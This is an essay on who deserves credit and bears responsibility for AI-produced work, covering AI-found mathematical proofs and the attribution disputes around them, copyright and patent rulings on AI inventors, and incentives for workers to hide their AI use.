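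One of Harris's readers suggests listing the AI system as a co-author and letting the humans answer for its part, since they already have to answer for the whole paper. Another replies, in effect, that credit for a paper's strengths should go to whoever will take the blame for its flaws. On that view, a company that wants praise for its software's successes must also accept liability for its failures.

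The first reader has a good case, because credit and blame depend on different things, and people often answer for work they did not do. A newspaper editor answers for a libellous article but gets little praise for its prose. If a journal separates credit from responsibility, it can tell readers truthfully who had the ideas and whom to contact about mistakes.

The drawback is that people who get no credit for a correct paper have less reason to accept blame for a wrong one. OpenAI had a commercial reason to volunteer, but a doctoral student who has spent three months checking a model's proof has no such reason, and she might fairly want her name on it.

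Fortnow describes a professor who writes a paper with a student by email, then discovers that the student was mostly pasting the messages into ChatGPT. The student should come off the paper, but Fortnow would find it strange to call the professor its only author. A short statement of what the model did would make the paper honest, whoever is listed as an author. The Leiden Declaration already calls for a section like this, so Harris and OpenAI could agree on its contents and still disagree about who should be listed.

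### When a computer has checked the proof

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed "Claude, Anthropic", that settled the problem Gallardo and Cowen had worked on. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. The problem was whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. The paper proves the answer is no by constructing an operator that has none.

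According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed it, and worked with Claude to improve the writing. The paper also credits OpenAI. On 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude had read a construction from an October result by OpenAI that had a more modest aim.

If journals need authors mainly to answer for mistakes, they need them less for a proof like this one. Lean accepts a theorem only if every step of the proof follows from the ones before, but it can't check whether the theorem is the one mathematicians had in mind. Anthropic acknowledges in its own files that no machine has compared the Lean statement with the paper's, and it lists small differences, such as an extra factor of two in one estimate.

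Outsiders can check whether a proof establishes the intended theorem. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof from its source files, ran it through three separate checking programs, and traced every definition to make sure that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had known of counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces since the 1980s, so a proof that covered only those would have added little. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a walkthrough of the construction for human readers.

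Nobody has to trust Claude or Anthropic to know that this proof is correct, so the publishers' argument for tying credit to responsibility is much weaker here, at least for correctness. But Lean does not check whether a paper cites the right people or whether a press release exaggerates. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of its August proofs, which a computer could check, but the complaints that followed were about things a computer could not check.

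### Earlier work left out

Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, objected that OpenAI's proof about packing spheres depended on an argument from a paper he had co-written in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, he said the company was deliberately "running roughshod" over earlier work.

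Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies group theory at Cambridge, was milder about another of the ten results. Its key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas correctly, and blamed the company's publicity, in which OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI later corrected that wording. It told the magazine that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

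The May result had drawn a similar complaint. The mathematician Melanie Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that very similar ideas in the literature had gone uncredited, which would be professional malpractice for a human who knew of them.

A mathematician who rediscovers an idea without having read about it has done nothing wrong, though she should cite the earlier paper once she learns of it. It is hard to tell whether a model found an idea independently or reproduced it from its training data, so the people who publish its work should search the literature as if it had copied. The Leiden Declaration asks for this kind of effort, and for an open admission when the search fails. People who skip the search are negligent in the ordinary sense, even if they never meant to take anyone's credit.

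The educator Bachman suggests in *The Leiden Declaration* that some loss of individual credit may be acceptable in exchange for faster progress, because proven mathematics belongs to humanity as a whole. That is reasonable for the thousands of papers that each influenced a model slightly. It does not excuse leaving out Miller's paper, since a citation takes one line and would not have delayed the proof.

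### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The model proved that in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, the speed at some point can become infinite within a finite time. Quanta Magazine reported that twelve hours earlier Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, had announced that they had found the same kind of breakdown in the Euler equations, which many regard as a step towards Navier–Stokes.

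Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and then pursued the same method. The pair had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In an account quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, Buckmaster says he asked whether the company had trained its model on their Codex sessions. He says he was told that the model did not look up user data, but got no answer about training. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, he also alleged that Bubeck had pressed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. When Buckmaster threatened to make their conversations public, Bubeck allegedly asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

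OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of the prize problems. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and that it offered the pair a joint announcement recognising their priority. It denies looking at their data to solve the problem, but says it is possible, though unlikely, that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

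TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denies trying to deprive Alpöge of credit and has apologised for one remark. TNW could not verify either side's account of the private conversations.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the two approaches appeared to be different. However, Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that, by Bubeck's account, the model solved the Euler problem by totally different means but used a method similar to the pair's in its Navier–Stokes proof. Two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, originally developed that method, so they deserve credit for it whichever side is right.

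Buckmaster and Alpöge deserve credit for their own result on the Euler equations whichever side is right. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI also took credit that belonged to them. The dispute is over who deserves credit, not whether anyone does. It is hard to resolve because even OpenAI can't say exactly what its model learned from. A complete record of the training data would help settle it.

There may still be a praise gap for the steps that the agents found by themselves. OpenAI told reporters that it had used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars. The company can take credit for building the model and deciding to try the problem, but perhaps no person deserves credit for the agents' best idea. The same may be true of parts of Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof, since they also used language models.

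### Works and inventions with no owner

Copyrights and patents also depend on who created something, and the computer scientist Stephen Thaler has tested whether an AI system can count as the creator. He applied to register a US copyright for a picture, listing his AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court agreed that the law requires a human author. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Thaler also named a system called DABUS as the inventor of a food container and a flashing beacon. An American appeals court in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023 both held that an inventor must be a person.

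Thaler's cases were simple in one respect, because he said the machine had done the creative work. Most users will say they did some of it themselves. The Copyright Office wrote in guidance from January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control over the output to make her its author. She can still have copyright in what she adds, such as her own changes or a creative arrangement of the generated material.

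Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, proposes a philosophical test of whether the person's reasons shaped the work as it developed, whether she could revise those reasons along the way, and whether she could reject the system's direction. Having the first idea or choosing the final version is not enough. The architect who rejected most of an agent's forty school plans and spent a week developing one would probably pass, but a user who typed one sentence and kept the first picture would not.

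Patent law gives credit for the idea behind an invention. Guidance issued by the US Patent and Trademark Office in November 2025 treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and requires that a human conceived the invention. That means having a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. Suppose a chemist asks an agent for a compound that kills a certain bacterium, and it proposes one she had never considered. She may see at once that the compound is valuable, but it is doubtful that she conceived it, and if no human did, nobody can validly patent it.

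An output having no owner is different from a praise gap, although one event can produce both. Countries grant ownership rights partly to encourage people to create and publish things. A machine needs no encouragement, though the people who pay to run it might. When nobody owns a picture, everyone is free to use it, so the public may gain.

The law can also give a work an owner when nobody deserves credit for it, just as an insurer can pay for a crash without being to blame. Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gave the copyright in a computer-generated work with no human author to whoever made the arrangements for its creation, though the government has since consulted on abolishing this rule.

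Requiring a human creator also gives people a reason to exaggerate their own contribution. The chemist may lose her patent if she admits that the agent had the idea, and may get it if she claims the idea as her own. But lying is risky, because a patent that names the wrong inventor can be invalid.

### Credit at work and the reason to hide AI

Some people in ordinary jobs also expect AI to reduce the credit they get for their work. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed 24 people, eight each from information technology, restaurants and bars, and health care. Ten expected to get less credit in a future with AI: two in IT, four in restaurants and bars, and four in health care. The group was very small, and the answers are guesses, since the interviews took place in early 2024 and few participants outside IT had used AI in their jobs.

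One doctor said that colleagues respect a doctor who remembers small details about a patient that others missed. If AI reminds every doctor of those details, patients will benefit but no doctor will stand out. An IT worker was less worried, reasoning that nobody looks down on a person for using a tool everyone uses. All eight restaurant and bar workers expected their social standing to rise because people would know they could work with AI.

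In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) argues that hiding AI use is reasonable when the AI's help is useful but a person may lose professional credit by admitting to it. Ye describes a study of Chinese newsrooms by Xiao and colleagues, in which journalists widely used AI to draft, summarise and translate. Many were reluctant to discuss it with co-workers, who might have thought them lazy or careless.

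A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive to hide AI use can be. In the experiment by Earp and colleagues, a blogger who used a standard language model received about 20 points less credit, out of 100, in Britain and America. Suppose a writer would lose 20 points by disclosing that she used AI, and readers discover one hidden use in twenty. If she cares only about her reputation, hiding it is the better choice unless she would lose more than 400 points when exposed, because 0.05 × 400 = 20. She has only 100 points to lose, so deterring her would require a further penalty, such as losing her job.

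Real writers also care about honesty. In *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?*, Fang and Lee (2025) list a writer's own values among the likely influences on disclosure, along with the risk of detection, the penalties, the writer's effort and whether other writers disclose. They drew the list from earlier research and do not yet know how the influences combine. Some of that research found that writers are much less likely to credit an AI system than a human collaborator.

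Institutions can try to catch people who hide their use of AI. In 2026 the organisers of ICML, a machine learning conference, used hidden prompts to find reviewers who had broken a ban on language models, then rejected hundreds of submissions linked to the suspect reviews. Ye objects that a detector cannot show which judgements a reviewer handed over to AI or whether she could defend them. Detectors can also be unreliable. Harris ran OpenAI's August statement through a detector, which classified the sentence about honest attribution as AI-generated, but he does not vouch for the result.

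Ye would prefer to reduce the penalty for disclosing AI use by having institutions distinguish between the tasks AI can do and protect the credit people earn by checking facts, interpreting sources and taking final responsibility. This seems right for a journalist who has a model translate an interview and then checks the translation with a native speaker. But a journalist who lets the model choose the angle of her article deserves less credit for it, and readers would be misled if she lost none.

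If she hides what the model did, she keeps the credit, and an honest colleague who worked the same way looks worse beside her. But she also takes on more of the blame. If the angle rests on a false claim, she can't explain where the claim came from without admitting that she hid the model's part.
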